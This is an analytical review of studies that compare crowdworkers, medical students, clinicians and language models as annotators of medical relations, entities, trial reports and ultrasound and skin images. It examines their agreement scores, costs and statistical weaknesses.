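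Aroyo and Welty see three possible sources of disagreement: an unclear sentence, a careless worker, or a relation that is hard to tell apart from another. Researchers can partly separate the three because each worker reads many sentences and many workers read each sentence. A careless worker disagrees with others across sentences, while an unclear sentence divides even careful workers. Aroyo and Welty also object to long guidelines, which they say produce agreement by forcing annotators to make choices they may not believe are right.

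This view has become influential. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, cites Aroyo and Welty among those who challenged the idea of a single correct label, and describes competitions that compare a model's predicted spread of labels with the annotators' actual spread. But unclear items are not the only cause of disagreement. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes disagreement caused by annotators' errors, instructions that leave the answer open, items that lack the necessary information, and questions that depend on personal values. In medical text, workers may also disagree because they don't know a word in a sentence that a doctor would find clear, and the CrowdTruth score would then be low, as it would be for an unclear sentence.

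Statistical evidence on the question depends on the researcher's assumptions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyses labels for whether one sentence follows from another. Under the assumption that each item has one correct answer, ambiguous items were about nine times as likely to be mislabelled, although the measure of ambiguity came from the labels themselves. Under the assumption that each annotator has their own correct answer, disagreement mostly reflected the annotators' stable habits. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping systematic disagreements between groups.

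### Labels and trained classifiers

Dumitrache and colleagues compared the labels with an answer key, then trained a classifier on each set and tested it on sentences not used in training. They also tried the labels of one randomly chosen worker per sentence, and the database's relations with no human check.

| F1 | Workers combined | One student | One worker | Database only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
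| Labels, cause | 0.907 | 0.844 | 0.664 | 0.656 |
| Labels, treat | 0.966 | 0.912 | slightly above the student | – |
| Classifier, cause | 0.642 | 0.638 | 0.483 | 0.575 |
| Classifier, treat | 0.854 | 0.832 | 0.811 | 0.856 |

Pooling workers' labels made a large difference for "cause". One worker's labels were barely better than the unchecked database, and a classifier trained on them did worse than one trained on the database. "Treat" was much easier. Even a single worker's labels scored slightly higher than the medical student's, and the classifier trained without human labels scored highest, although the top three did not differ significantly. The "treat" results are therefore little evidence of whether anyone's medical knowledge helped.

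Dumitrache and colleagues report that the crowd's lead in label quality was significant for "treat" but not for "cause". They give a p-value of 0.002 for "treat", but their test statistic gives about 0.02. *Achieving Expert-Level Annotation Quality with CrowdTruth*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers covering 902 sentences, reports the same gap for "cause", 0.907 to 0.844, as significant, with a p-value of 0.007.

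They also report a significant difference between the two "cause" classifiers, whose F1 scores were 0.642 with crowd labels and 0.638 with student labels. The earlier paper presents this as a sign that crowd labels are at least as good for training. But McNemar's test, which they used, compares how many sentences each classifier gets right rather than their F1 scores. The significant difference therefore favors the student-trained classifier, which got 81.8% of sentences right against 78.4%. The crowd-trained classifier found more of the true causes (recall of 0.743 against 0.604) but raised more false alarms (precision of 0.565 against 0.672), and the two effects nearly cancel in F1.

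Label quality stopped improving noticeably at about ten workers per sentence, and Dumitrache and colleagues kept at least that many after removing careless workers. In the follow-up, the point was around eight. Training on all 3,984 sentences raised the crowd-trained classifier's score on "treat" to 0.880, compared with 0.736 for the database, but its score on "cause" stayed at 0.640, compared with the database's 0.619.

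### Different mistakes

Dumitrache and colleagues found that students tended to mark a relation they knew to be true even when the sentence did not state it. One sentence says that a man was the first to describe the relation between hemophilia and hemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease, but doesn't say what the relation is. Students marked "cause" because hemophilia does cause the joint disease. In another sentence, doctors found a liver tumor in one patient "as well as the presence of ascites", a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. The student again marked "cause". Distant supervision makes this mistake more likely because it selects pairs that are actually related.

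Workers more often noticed a relation but attached it to the wrong words. In a sentence about "influenza treatments such as antivirals and antibiotics", some ticked "treats" as the relation between antivirals and antibiotics, though it is influenza that these drugs treat. If only a few workers make this mistake, the others outvote them.

Workers, like the students, can be misled by what they already know. One sentence says that too much insulin secretion raises the chance of diabetes and that inhibiting it helps to prevent the disease. The crowd gave "insulin treats diabetes" a score of 0.949, but the researchers ruled it wrong. Most people have heard that insulin treats diabetes, so the workers may have relied on that knowledge instead of the sentence.

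Crowdworkers missed some relations too. One sentence described how pigs prone to malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anesthetics, responded to the drug dantrolene. The student marked a "treat" relation, but most workers didn't. The researchers agreed with the student, whose knowledge of the drug would have helped.

The contrast in kinds of mistake doesn't show how often each kind occurred. In the follow-up, which pools the two relations, 89.9% of the students' positive labels were correct, against 86.0% of the crowd's. The students had lower recall, finding 89.0% of the true relations against the crowd's 96.2%. On these figures, the students missed true relations more often than they marked false ones.

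### Testing the claim of parity

The crowd's best score on "cause" depends on a cut-off of 0.7, the value at which its labels agreed most with the students'. At 0.5, the crowd's F1 falls to 0.838, just below the students' 0.844. A crowdsourcing project with no experts could not find the best cut-off this way. The best cut-off also varies widely between tasks. In the follow-up, it was 0.6 for the medical sentences, 0.4 for identifying events in tweets and 0.05 for marking events in news.

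The answer key has a more serious weakness. When the crowd (at that cut-off) and the student agreed, Dumitrache and colleagues accepted their label as correct, and they settled the disagreements themselves. For "cause", in the earlier set of 902 sentences, they accepted 755 labels and decided 147. Any mistake that the crowd and the student shared counts as correct for both, and the crowd's entire lead comes from the 147 decisions. The reported p-value of 0.007 implies that the researchers sided with the crowd in roughly 90 of them and with the student in roughly 57. They had designed the scoring method they were testing, and they do not report being blinded to the source of each label.

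Some of the researchers' published rulings are hard to reconcile. One sentence says that patients with Von Willebrand's disease may have frequent bleeding into the joints when levels of Factor VIII, a clotting protein, are low. Another lists pellagra as a disease caused by a lack of niacin. Neither sentence mentions giving the substance to anyone, and in both cases the student marked "treat" and no worker did. The researchers ruled against the student on Factor VIII and for the student on niacin. A third sentence says that a trial "did not find estrogen to be effective" for hot flashes, and that this casts doubt on the trial. The researchers ruled that the sentence states that estrogen treats hot flashes and counted the student's "no" as a mistake, though a literal reader could easily agree with the student.

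Gerhard Wohlgenannt wrote in a 2017 review of *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* that relabelling the experts' judgments biased the evaluation. In that follow-up, a single author ruled on each disagreement, and both relations had the same cut-off. The crowd's lead shrank to 0.908 against 0.895, which was not significant. Wohlgenannt also suspected that an ordinary vote with a lower threshold, such as 30% of workers, would do as well as the CrowdTruth score. The published results do not settle this. A vote requiring half of the workers scored 0.847, with higher precision (0.924) but much lower recall (0.781), as would be expected if the threshold were too high. Measured against the students' labels alone, that vote did about as well as the CrowdTruth score on the medical sentences.

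A student judged only the relation that the database listed for a sentence, whereas a crowdworker could tick both "treat" and "cause". If the student confirmed "treat", the researchers could reuse that answer as a "no" for "cause", although nobody had asked the student about causes. The database relation was "treat" for only 1,043 of the 3,984 sentences, so many of the students' negative labels for "treat" probably arose in this way. Students may never have had a chance to mark some of the relations they appear to have missed.

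Dumitrache and colleagues dropped 47 disputed labels that they could not decide, 32 for "cause" and 15 for "treat". They argue that this hurts their method, which they designed for ambiguous sentences. But the workers were not always divided on these. For example, "Will giving acetaminophen prevent the pain of the immunization?" received a crowd score of 0.995 for "treat", and a sentence on diabetes and diabetic neuropathy received 0.977 for "cause", so both were very clear by that measure.

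The paper also proposes a weighted F1, in which a sentence counts for more if the workers' votes on it were clear. This widens the crowd's lead on "cause" labels, with scores of 0.963 against 0.861. But the weights come from the workers' own votes, so a wrong label lowers the crowd's score only slightly if those votes were unclear.

Finally, the study compares a panel with one person. Dumitrache and colleagues acknowledge that several experts per sentence would have been better. In their earlier work, two medical experts choosing among the relations for 90 sentences agreed only 30% of the time, which suggests how much one expert's answer can vary. Aroyo and Welty report that where experts did agree, the crowd's most popular answer matched theirs in 95% of cases, which is good evidence that lay readers can handle the clearer sentences.

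Aroyo and Welty also report average accuracies over twelve relations of 81% for the crowd and 79% for experts. The experts' average is lower only because of one vague relation, "associated with", on which they scored 31% and the crowd 87%. Without it, the experts average 84% and the crowd 80%. The experts did much better than the crowd on "diagnose" (89% to 72%) and "symptom" (79% to 63%). Even if the crowd matched the experts on "cause" and "treat", it might not match them on other relations.

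### What the labels cost

Dumitrache and colleagues put the price at $0.66 per sentence for all the workers and $2.00 for one student, which makes the crowd a third of the students' cost, although they state two thirds. The two-thirds figure probably includes the two supporting tasks. The earlier paper lists ten payments of $0.04 for completing terms, fifteen of $0.05 for choosing relations and ten of $0.01 for marking direction. These total $1.25, or 62.5% of $2.00. The follow-up gives both ratios, with the crowd costing two thirds as much as the experts in one place and the experts costing three times as much as the crowd in another.

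The researchers were limited more by the students' availability than by money, so the other 3,009 sentences have only crowd labels.

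## Marking drugs, diseases and trial details in medical text

Dumitrache and colleagues asked workers to judge how two medical terms were related, after a program had found the terms. Other researchers have asked workers to find the terms themselves by highlighting every drug, disease or patient group in a text. They want to use these labels to train software that matches patients to clinical trials or searches the medical literature.

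### Drug names and doses

Some of this work needs very little medical knowledge. In *Web 2.0-Based Crowdsourcing for High-Quality Gold Standard Development*, Zhai, Lingren and colleagues (2013) split 1,042 clinical trial announcements, which list the conditions patients must meet to join a trial, into 3,400 short passages. Five CrowdFlower workers read each passage and highlighted the names of specific drugs, such as "vancomycin", and types of medication, such as "antibiotics", "chemotherapy" or "study drug". The researchers kept any phrase that at least two workers had marked.

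Workers had to pass a quiz and then label four training passages correctly. A fifth of all passages had known answers, and the platform blocked anyone who got fewer than half of these exactly right and did not improve after a warning. Only 156 of the 1,144 people who tried the task passed.

The combined crowd labels had an F1 of 0.87 for drug names and 0.73 for medication types. The gold labels came from two college graduates on the research staff, not from clinicians. These two agreed at an F1 of 0.94 for names and 0.88 for types, so the crowd was much further behind on types. Zhai and colleagues think types are harder because their definition is less clear. A worker who knows that vancomycin is a drug may still be unsure whether "other drugs" counts as a type.

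In a second round, new workers saw the first round's highlights for 200 passages and could add or remove highlights. This raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.90 for names and from 0.69 to 0.76 for types. It cost about 71 cents per passage, compared with 19 cents for the original labels.

The highest score, 0.96, came from a task in which workers clicked on pairs to match drugs with details such as dose, form and frequency. The staff had already marked the drugs and details, so workers didn't have to highlight any text. In a sentence that prescribes one puff of Advair and one tablet of Singulair, the word order shows which amount goes with which drug, so a reader can match them without knowing what either drug does.

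Each of the two main crowd jobs cost $653. The staff's labels cost $2,611 for names and types and $897 for linking, so using the crowd saved 75% on the first job but only 27% on the second. These savings don't account for the cost of the gold labels needed to train and monitor the workers.

### Diseases

In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts*, Good, Nanis and Su (2014) asked Mechanical Turk workers to highlight diseases in 593 abstracts from the NCBI Disease Corpus, which trained annotators had already labelled. The original annotators followed nearly 1,000 words of guidelines and could consult a medical database. Whether they included "early onset" in "early onset colorectal cancer" probably depended on whether the database had an entry with those words. Good and colleagues gave the workers simpler rules with animated examples. They also dropped the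 original tasks of sorting the diseases into categories and matching each one to a database entry.

Of the 346 people who took a qualification test, 145 passed and went on to label abstracts. They practised on four abstracts, and after each one they saw what they had missed or wrongly marked. Fifteen workers then read each abstract, and each worker earned six cents per abstract.

Requiring more workers to agree on a phrase raised precision but lowered recall. When the researchers kept every phrase that anyone had marked, they found 98% of the diseases, but only 44% of the phrases were correct. When they required all fifteen workers to agree, 98% of the phrases were correct, but they found only 27% of the diseases. Requiring six votes gave the best balance, with a precision of 0.862, a recall of 0.883 and an F1 of 0.872. One worker would have had an F1 of 0.78, and the gain from adding workers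 levelled off at about eight. The project took nine days and cost $573.60, a little under a dollar per abstract.

The score is somewhat optimistic, because Good and colleagues chose the six-vote cut-off by comparing the results with the gold labels. They had also refined the task over several rounds using the same corpus. In a test on 100 other abstracts, software scored 0.739 when trained on the crowd's labels and 0.785 when trained on the gold labels.

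Some of the crowd's apparent mistakes are debatable. In one sentence, 13 of the 15 workers marked "febrile convulsions", following their instructions to mark symptoms. The gold labels leave this phrase out, although they include "benign familial infantile convulsions" elsewhere. In another abstract, only two workers marked "von Willebrand" in the phrase "von Willebrand factor". The gold labels mark "von Willebrand" as a disease, but the full phrase names a protein.

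### Conditions and laboratory tests

Before either of these projects, Yetisgen-Yildiz, Solti and colleagues (*Preliminary Experience with Amazon's Mechanical Turk for Annotating Medical Named Entities*, 2010) had crowdworkers mark three kinds of term, with much less screening. Four workers read each of 100 trial announcements, and a medically trained member of the research team made the gold labels. The scores below are for text that at least two workers marked. An exact match has the same first and last word as the gold phrase, while an overlap match only has to share some of its words.

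| | Average length of gold phrase | F1, exact match | F1, overlap match | Cost for 100 announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medications | 1.8 words | 0.68 | 0.76 | $26.11 |
| Medical conditions | 3.2 words | 0.65 | 0.86 | $42.61 |
| Laboratory tests | 5.3 words | 0.45 | 0.68 | $21.49 |

The costs include bonuses, which the researchers added after a failed first attempt. They first offered one cent per announcement for marking conditions, and after 71 hours the job was only two thirds done. Workers tended to mark the first one or two conditions and ignore the rest. The researchers then paid five cents, plus a cent for every phrase on which at least three workers agreed, and workers finished the job in just over seven hours. For medications, raising the base rate sped up the work but had little effect on accuracy.

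*An adaptive annotation approach for biomedical entity and relation recognition* (Yimam, Biemann and colleagues, 2016) cites this experiment as evidence that lay workers can label things they understand, such as medications, but that finer distinctions require medical professionals. The experiment did not test any finer distinctions, though the claim may be true. Yetisgen-Yildiz and colleagues concluded that Mechanical Turk was very promising for large medical collections. When overlaps count as correct, their workers even did better on conditions than on medications. Much of the workers' difficulty was in marking the exact boundaries of a phrase.

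### Why boundaries are hard to pool

Take one of the laboratory tests in the 2010 guidelines, "Platelet count >=100,000 cells/mL". Suppose that two workers mark "Platelet count", a third adds the number, and a fourth marks the whole phrase. All four have found the test. Yetisgen-Yildiz and colleagues counted votes separately for each word, so the result depends on the cut-off:

- At one vote, the result is the whole phrase, which is correct.
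- At two votes, it is "Platelet count >=100,000", which only one worker marked.
- At three or four votes, it is "Platelet count".

A higher vote cut-off makes the surviving labels more trustworthy when workers choose a category, but when they highlight text, it also cuts words off the ends of correct phrases. In the 2010 experiment, raising the cut-off from two votes to three reduced the exact score for laboratory tests from 0.45 to 0.18, while the overlap score fell only from 0.68 to 0.54. Lowering the cut-off to one vote doesn't solve the problem, because it lets in every stray highlight.

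Counting votes for whole phrases has a different drawback, because even careful workers can spread their votes so thinly that no phrase wins. Dumitrache and colleagues' workers chose among fourteen options, but a sentence of twenty words contains 210 possible unbroken phrases. Exact scoring also counts each misplaced boundary as two errors, a missed phrase and a wrongly marked one. If workers find all 100 diseases in a text but misplace a boundary in 20 of them, precision and recall are both 0.80.

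Workers may also share a convention that differs from the gold standard, as they did with part-of-speech tags. In Good and colleagues' study, eleven of fifteen workers included the words "X-linked recessive" when marking the name of Lesch-Nyhan syndrome. The gold label excluded those words, though other gold labels include similar ones.

Annotators with medical training disagree about which words to mark, as annotators of restaurant reviews do. In *Using Synthetic Health Care Data to Leverage Large Language Models* (2025), medical annotators agreed at an F1 of only 0.73 for drugs and 0.48 for procedures. They often disagreed about how many words to include at the start of a phrase, such as the part of the body where a procedure took place.

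### Drug interactions

An interaction between two drugs is more complicated to record than a drug name. Hochheiser, Ning and colleagues (2016), in *Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling*, studied official product labels, which manufacturers write and regulators approve. They focused on cases where one drug changes how the body absorbs, breaks down or removes another. Annotators had to select the relevant sentences, name both drugs, identify which one affects the other, and record whether the label reports an interaction or rules one out. They also recorded whether the label gives the size of the effect, but this did not affect the scores.

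The non-experts were students with some basic knowledge of chemistry, not anonymous crowdworkers. The researchers knew them personally and trained them for half a day. Three students finished, as did one expert, a pharmacy professional with more than five years of research experience in drug interactions. A second expert gave up because of problems with the annotation software. Two other experts had agreed on the gold labels in an earlier project.

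Across 205 sections of product labels, the expert had an F1 of 0.68 and the students had 0.66, 0.67 and 0.61. Each score is for one annotator, so the students came close to the expert without pooling their votes. A selection counted as a match if its sentences overlapped the gold ones, even if the boundaries differed.

In one part of the study, software suggested interactions in advance. The gold standard for that part contained 151 interactions, and the software had found 42 of them. Each student accepted about 30 of these correct suggestions and found 60 to 66 of the 109 interactions the software had missed. The expert accepted 19 of the correct suggestions and found 50 of the missed interactions. All four people overlooked a large share of the interactions, and the expert overlooked the most. However, each student also accepted five to seven of the software's 93 false suggestions, while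 the expert rejected them all.

Hochheiser and colleagues suggest that the expert may have relied too much on background knowledge or read the guidelines too strictly. The first explanation would fit what Dumitrache and colleagues saw in medical students, but one expert is too few to show a pattern. Hochheiser and colleagues also could not identify which kinds of label text were harder for non-experts.

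### Patients, treatments and outcomes in trial reports

For *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes*, Nye, Yang and colleagues (2018) collected 5,000 abstracts of randomized trials and had them labelled in two steps. First, Mechanical Turk workers highlighted everything about the participants, the interventions (treatments and whatever the trial compared them with) and the outcomes. At least three workers read each abstract for each category, and 579 took part in total. Workers then labelled details inside the highlights, such as ages, sample sizes and types of treatment.

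People with medical training labelled 200 of the abstracts. Two medical students did the highlighting, and three freelancers (two doctors and a fourth-year medical student) added the detailed labels.

| | Participants | Interventions | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting: kappa between the two medical students | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Detailed labels: average kappa among the three freelancers | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
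| Highlighting: F1 of combined crowd labels | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Detailed labels: F1 of combined crowd labels | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Agreement among the medically trained annotators was lower for the detailed labels in all three columns. Different people did the two steps, so the extra detail may not explain the whole drop. The crowd's score also fell for participants and interventions but rose for outcomes, although Nye and colleagues report that the crowd's performance fell. The two crowd scores don't show exactly how much harder the detailed labels were, because workers in the second step had the relevant text highlighted for them and the researchers had kept only the better workers for the more technical tasks.

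Individual workers' highlights were poor, with F1 scores of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10 against the crowd's combined labels. For participants, 90% of the words kept by a simple majority vote were right, but the vote found only 51% of the words that the students had marked. Nye and colleagues instead used HMMCrowd, an extension of Dawid and Skene's method that accounts for highlighted words coming in unbroken runs. It found 76% of the words, with 72% precision. For outcomes, it scored lower than the plain Dawid-Skene method (0.59 against 0.63), but they wanted to miss as little as possible because the second step could not recover anything the first had left out.

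Nye and colleagues illustrate the task with a trial of the drug Org 2766 in children with autism. Much of the work is ordinary reading. The abstract describes "Fourteen children", 12 with one diagnosis and 2 with another, aged "between 5 and 13". Workers labelled such details and matched them to MeSH terms, the standard headings that librarians use to index medical papers.

| Words in the abstract | Label or heading | What the decision takes |
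|---|---|---|
| "Fourteen" | Full sample size | Reading: 12 and 2 add up to 14 |
| "children", "5 and 13" | Age: young | Reading |
| "autism" | Condition: disease | General knowledge |
| "20 mg Org 2766" | Drug treatment | Reading: the dose gives it away |
| "20 mg Org 2766" | Heading "Adrenocorticotropic Hormone" | Knowing that the drug is related to this hormone |
| "Aberrant Behavior Checklist ratings" | Mental outcome: behavior | Reading |
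| "Aberrant Behavior Checklist ratings" | Heading "Stereotyped Behavior" | Knowing what the checklist measures |

Workers chose from the headings that librarians had already given the article, so they could sometimes, but not always, find the right ones by elimination. In the illustration, the drug also has the heading "Child Development Disorders, Pervasive", which describes the patients. Practice would not have helped much with the rarer headings, since 87% of the 6,963 in the collection appear in ten abstracts or fewer. Several workers said they were nurses or had other medical training, so the crowd was not entirely lay.

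*Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* (2026) similarly distinguishes what a text states openly from what a reader has to infer. If a sentence says that a skin disease developed "because of" an infection, a non-expert may be able to identify the cause without having heard of the disease or the infection.

Expert labels in a corpus of this kind can still be revised. In *EvidenceOutcomes*, Zhou, Newbury and colleagues (2025) had three annotators re-mark the outcomes in 140 of Nye and colleagues' abstracts, using guidelines developed with clinicians. A model trained on 500 other abstracts scored 0.76 on those 140 when judged word by word and 0.69 when judged on whole phrases.

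### Patients' own posts

Posts by patients are less technical but present a different difficulty. For *RedHOT*, Wadhwa, Khetan and colleagues (2022) collected 22,000 posts from Reddit forums about 24 health conditions. At least three Mechanical Turk workers read each post and highlighted questions, personal experiences and claims that a treatment or other factor causes an outcome. In claims that were not also personal experiences, workers then marked the patients, interventions and outcomes. They were paid $9 an hour for the first step and $11 for the second, plus bonuses.

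Someone who writes that their doctor prescribed a drug and their symptoms went away is describing an experience. A reader could also take it as a claim that the drug works, and workers had instructions to mark both. This requires judging how other people will read a post, and medical training would not obviously help with that. Individual workers' labels, scored against the workers' combined labels, had an F1 of 0.70 for questions but only 0.43 for claims and 0.31 for experiences.

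Majority votes did better, scoring between 0.58 and 0.84 in the first step and between 0.70 and 0.92 in the second, against gold labels for 100 samples in each. Wadhwa and colleagues, who are computer scientists, made these gold labels themselves, though they call them "expert". The scores show that workers could follow the researchers' instructions, but not that they understood the medicine as a doctor would. The researchers acknowledge that many workers may not know that "SSRI" refers to a common type of antidepressant, and so may not mark it as an intervention.

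### Clinicians and language models

In recent work, the cheap alternative to an expert is usually a language model. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same disease corpus that Good and colleagues had used. With exact matching and no categories, its F1 was 0.57 with a short prompt, 0.67 with the original annotators' guidelines, and 0.73 after it had revised those guidelines based on its own errors. The crowd's F1 was well above this, at 0.87, but the workers had received feedback on practice abstracts and the researchers had tuned the vote cut-off. When the model also had to assign categories, its best score was 0.58, even with guidelines that a human expert had helped to revise.

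GPT-4o often skipped the most frequent terms, including "tumor" and "DM". It treated "MD" as the abbreviation for myotonic dystrophy, but these abstracts can use "DM" because the database behind the corpus already used "MD" for muscular dystrophy. Much of the information GPT-4o lacked was about the corpus's conventions, which Good and colleagues had taught their workers through examples.

In other studies, annotators mark only whether a patient has a condition, which avoids the boundary problem. In *The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models* (2025), physicians, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 searched health records for existing illnesses. Only GPT-4's results differed significantly from the physicians', and the counts for individual conditions suggest that GPT-4 was better. For dyslipidemia (abnormal levels of fat in the blood), the physicians missed 10 of 77 cases and GPT-4 missed 3. *Note-Level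 Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with two human annotators on 17 features, such as weakness and falls, in 100 notes. The model agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, tested 46 models on a harder version of the task and found lower scores. The models labelled 380 hospital notes for 29 conditions, and a reader sometimes had to infer a condition from a medication or test result. Meta's Llama 3.3 had the best F1, 72.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 72.2%. All of these models are several generations old, so the scores probably understate what current ones can do. A medical student produced the gold labels for one hospital and a first-year radiology resident produced them for the other, under a senior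 radiologist's supervision. Only one of them labelled each note, so the agreement between human readers is unknown.

The review *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* (2026) found 33 studies that checked a model against human labels. Clinicians made the labels in 22 of them and trained non-experts, such as medical students and researchers, in 10. None of the studies included untrained lay workers.

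*A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (2025) did include lay people, who judged summaries of medical text. GPT-4 agreed with these non-experts 64% of the time and with experts 51% of the time, although the margins of error overlap. The non-experts had trouble spotting factual errors in long documents, so the researchers left two sets of documents out of that comparison. A model that agrees with lay readers may therefore miss the same errors they do.

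Clinicians' pay varies widely. Wadhwa and colleagues hired doctors through the freelance site Upwork for $15 to $20 an hour to judge whether medical papers were relevant to patients' claims. That is less than twice what they paid crowdworkers for the second step. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of language models' advice on how urgently patients need care, physicians in the United States earned $200 an hour and those elsewhere $125.

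## Lung ultrasound and skin lesions labelled through a phone game

Lay people can often tell from the rest of a sentence that an unfamiliar word names a drug, but an ultrasound scan offers them far fewer clues, so they have to be taught what to look for. Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, taught them through DiagnosUs, an iPhone app whose users compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. They concluded that the players reached expert-level accuracy. The players did match single experts overall, but their lead came from clips of clear lungs, and they mislabelled half of the clips showing the milder of two abnormal patterns.

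### B-lines and the rules of the game

B-lines are bright streaks on a lung ultrasound that start at the lining of the lung, reach the bottom of the image and move as the patient breathes. They are a sign of lung congestion, which can come from heart failure, pneumonia or inflammatory lung disease. Players sorted six-second clips from an emergency department into three classes: no B-lines, one or more discrete (separate) lines, and confluent lines, which form a thicker band. A clip with more than one pattern went into the most severe class.

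Six specialists with advanced training in lung ultrasound (four emergency physicians, a radiologist and a sonographer) each labelled all 393 clips independently, and the majority label served as the gold standard. Duggan and colleagues used 195 of these clips to train the players and 198, from other patients, to test them.

Anyone could join the game. After each answer on a clip with a known label, the app showed the player the correct class. It also scored players by the share of their last 50 answers on these clips that were correct. An answer counted only if the player's score was at least 80% at the time. Test clips appeared at random among the others, without feedback. In a 138-hour contest, 426 people gave 99,238 answers, but only 34,363 of these, from 114 people, passed the filter. Prizes totalled $1,100.

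The clips with known labels came equally from the three classes, so nobody could reach 80% by always answering "no B-lines". But experts had labelled only 195 of them. For another 1,991 clips, the top players' votes decided the label once one class led by three votes or the clip had received 15 votes. The app then used that label as the correct answer for everyone else. If the early top players shared a misconception, later players would have learned it from the game, and those who agreed with it would have scored higher.

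### Testing an expert against the other experts

The crowd's majority label matched the gold standard on 87.9% of the test clips. The six experts ranged from 77.2% to 90.9%, averaging 85.0%. The difference between the crowd and the average expert was not significant, and two experts scored higher than the crowd.

This comparison favors the experts because each expert's own vote helped set the standard. Suppose five experts split three to two between "none" and "discrete", and the sixth says "discrete". The six votes are tied, and Duggan and colleagues broke ties at random, so the sixth expert has an even chance of being marked right. If the standard came from the other five alone, the sixth expert would be marked wrong.

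Duggan and colleagues therefore also scored each expert against the majority of the other five. The experts' average fell to 80.8%, while the crowd's score against the same five-person standards stayed almost unchanged at 87.4%. The difference was now significant, and the crowd outscored all six experts.

The crowd still had the advantage of numbers, with about 41 counted votes per clip compared with one from an expert. Seven filtered votes came close to the crowd's best score, so a project could use far fewer than 41. Duggan and colleagues did not compare the crowd with a panel of two or three experts.

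### Scores for each class

| | Test clips | Crowd (%) | Average expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 99.3 | 91.5 |
| Discrete B-lines | 36 | 50.0 | 63.9 |
| Confluent B-lines | 24 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| All clips | 198 | 87.9 | 85.0 |
| Classes weighted equally | 198 | 76.1 | 78.2 |
| Classes weighted equally, tested expert left out of the standard | 198 | 76.9 | 71.2 |

Clear lungs made up 70% of the test clips, so someone who answered "no B-lines" every time would have scored 70%. The crowd got 137 of the 138 clear clips right, about 11 more than the average expert. It got 18 of the 36 clips with discrete lines right, five fewer than the average expert, although that difference was not significant. At these rates, the crowd would get more clips right than the average expert only if clear clips outnumbered discrete-line clips by about 1.8 to 1. The ratio was 3.8 to 1 in the test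 set, but it could be much lower among patients with suspected heart failure.

When each class has equal weight, the average expert is two points ahead of the crowd, but the standard still includes the experts' own votes. Correcting for those votes as well puts the crowd almost six points ahead of a single expert. This is the study's best evidence for the crowd, though it is based on only 60 abnormal clips.

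The majority rule may explain part of the crowd's trouble with discrete lines. When Duggan and colleagues ranked clips by the share of votes for "discrete", a clip with discrete lines ranked above a clip from another class about 95% of the time. Many of the discrete-line clips that the crowd mislabelled therefore probably received a fair number of "discrete" votes. A lower cut-off for that class would have identified more of them, but also produced some false alarms.

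Some of the crowd labels counted as errors may be correct. The six experts were unanimous on only 52.5% of the test clips. Their agreement averaged 60% on the clips where the crowd missed the gold label, against 89% on the others. Duggan and colleagues suggest that the disputed clips may be truly ambiguous. They had no outside test to check this, because expert opinion is the only established standard for B-lines.

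### Who the players were

Of the 114 people whose votes counted, 60 (53%) reported medical experience, and they cast 65% of the counted votes. Players chose whether to give these details, and the researchers could not tell a first-year student from a practising doctor. Duggan and colleagues acknowledge that the players may be semi-skilled labellers and not typical of the public. They think the method works because it selects people who do the task well. That is a reasonable answer for someone buying labels, but selecting players this way makes the study weak evidence about lay people. The researchers did not report separate scores for players without medical experience.

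*Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023) used the same app and a similar crowd. Players marked features such as dots and blood vessels in magnified photographs of moles. Of the 190 players who gave an occupation, 12% were physicians and 38% were medical students. Experts had agreed so poorly on 31 detailed features that the researchers merged them into nine broader ones and dropped three of those. The crowd's good agreement with experts therefore applies only to features that experts can identify fairly consistently.

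Centaur Labs runs DiagnosUs and sells labelling to medical institutions. Its employee Erik Duhaime co-authored both studies and two others on the app, one on skin lesions and one on blood cells.

### Diagnosing skin lesions

In the skin-lesion study, *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* (Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood, 2024), players sorted 1,511 test images into seven lesion types, including melanoma and ordinary moles. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed the cancers, so their gold-standard labels did not depend on an expert's reading of the photograph.

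The average player was right 42.7% of the time, but a randomly chosen answer was right 56.9% of the time because better players answered more often. Taking the most common of about 24 answers per image raised accuracy to 78.2%, compared with 74.7% for a single dermatologist. Eight answers per image were enough to match the dermatologist.

Ordinary moles made up 60.1% of the images, so answering "mole" every time would give that accuracy overall, but an average of only 14% over the seven lesion types. The crowd's average over the seven types was also 78.2%, so the large share of moles did not raise its score. Relying on one top player per image gave almost the same overall accuracy (78.0%) but a much lower average over the types (69.0%).

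Weighting each vote by the player's accuracy on training images raised the crowd's score to 79.6%. Hasan and colleagues report gains of around three to four points for their best methods. However, among the methods that did not use information on how common each lesion is, the best combined weighting with selecting the top four players for each image and reached 80.5%, a gain of 2.3 points.

The comparison with dermatologists is indirect because their 74.7% comes from an earlier study. That study gave a range of 70.8% to 78.6%, and the crowd's score falls just inside that range. The players had also practised on images from the same collection, with feedback. Of the players, 56.5% were medical students, and only 10.3% said they had no medical experience.

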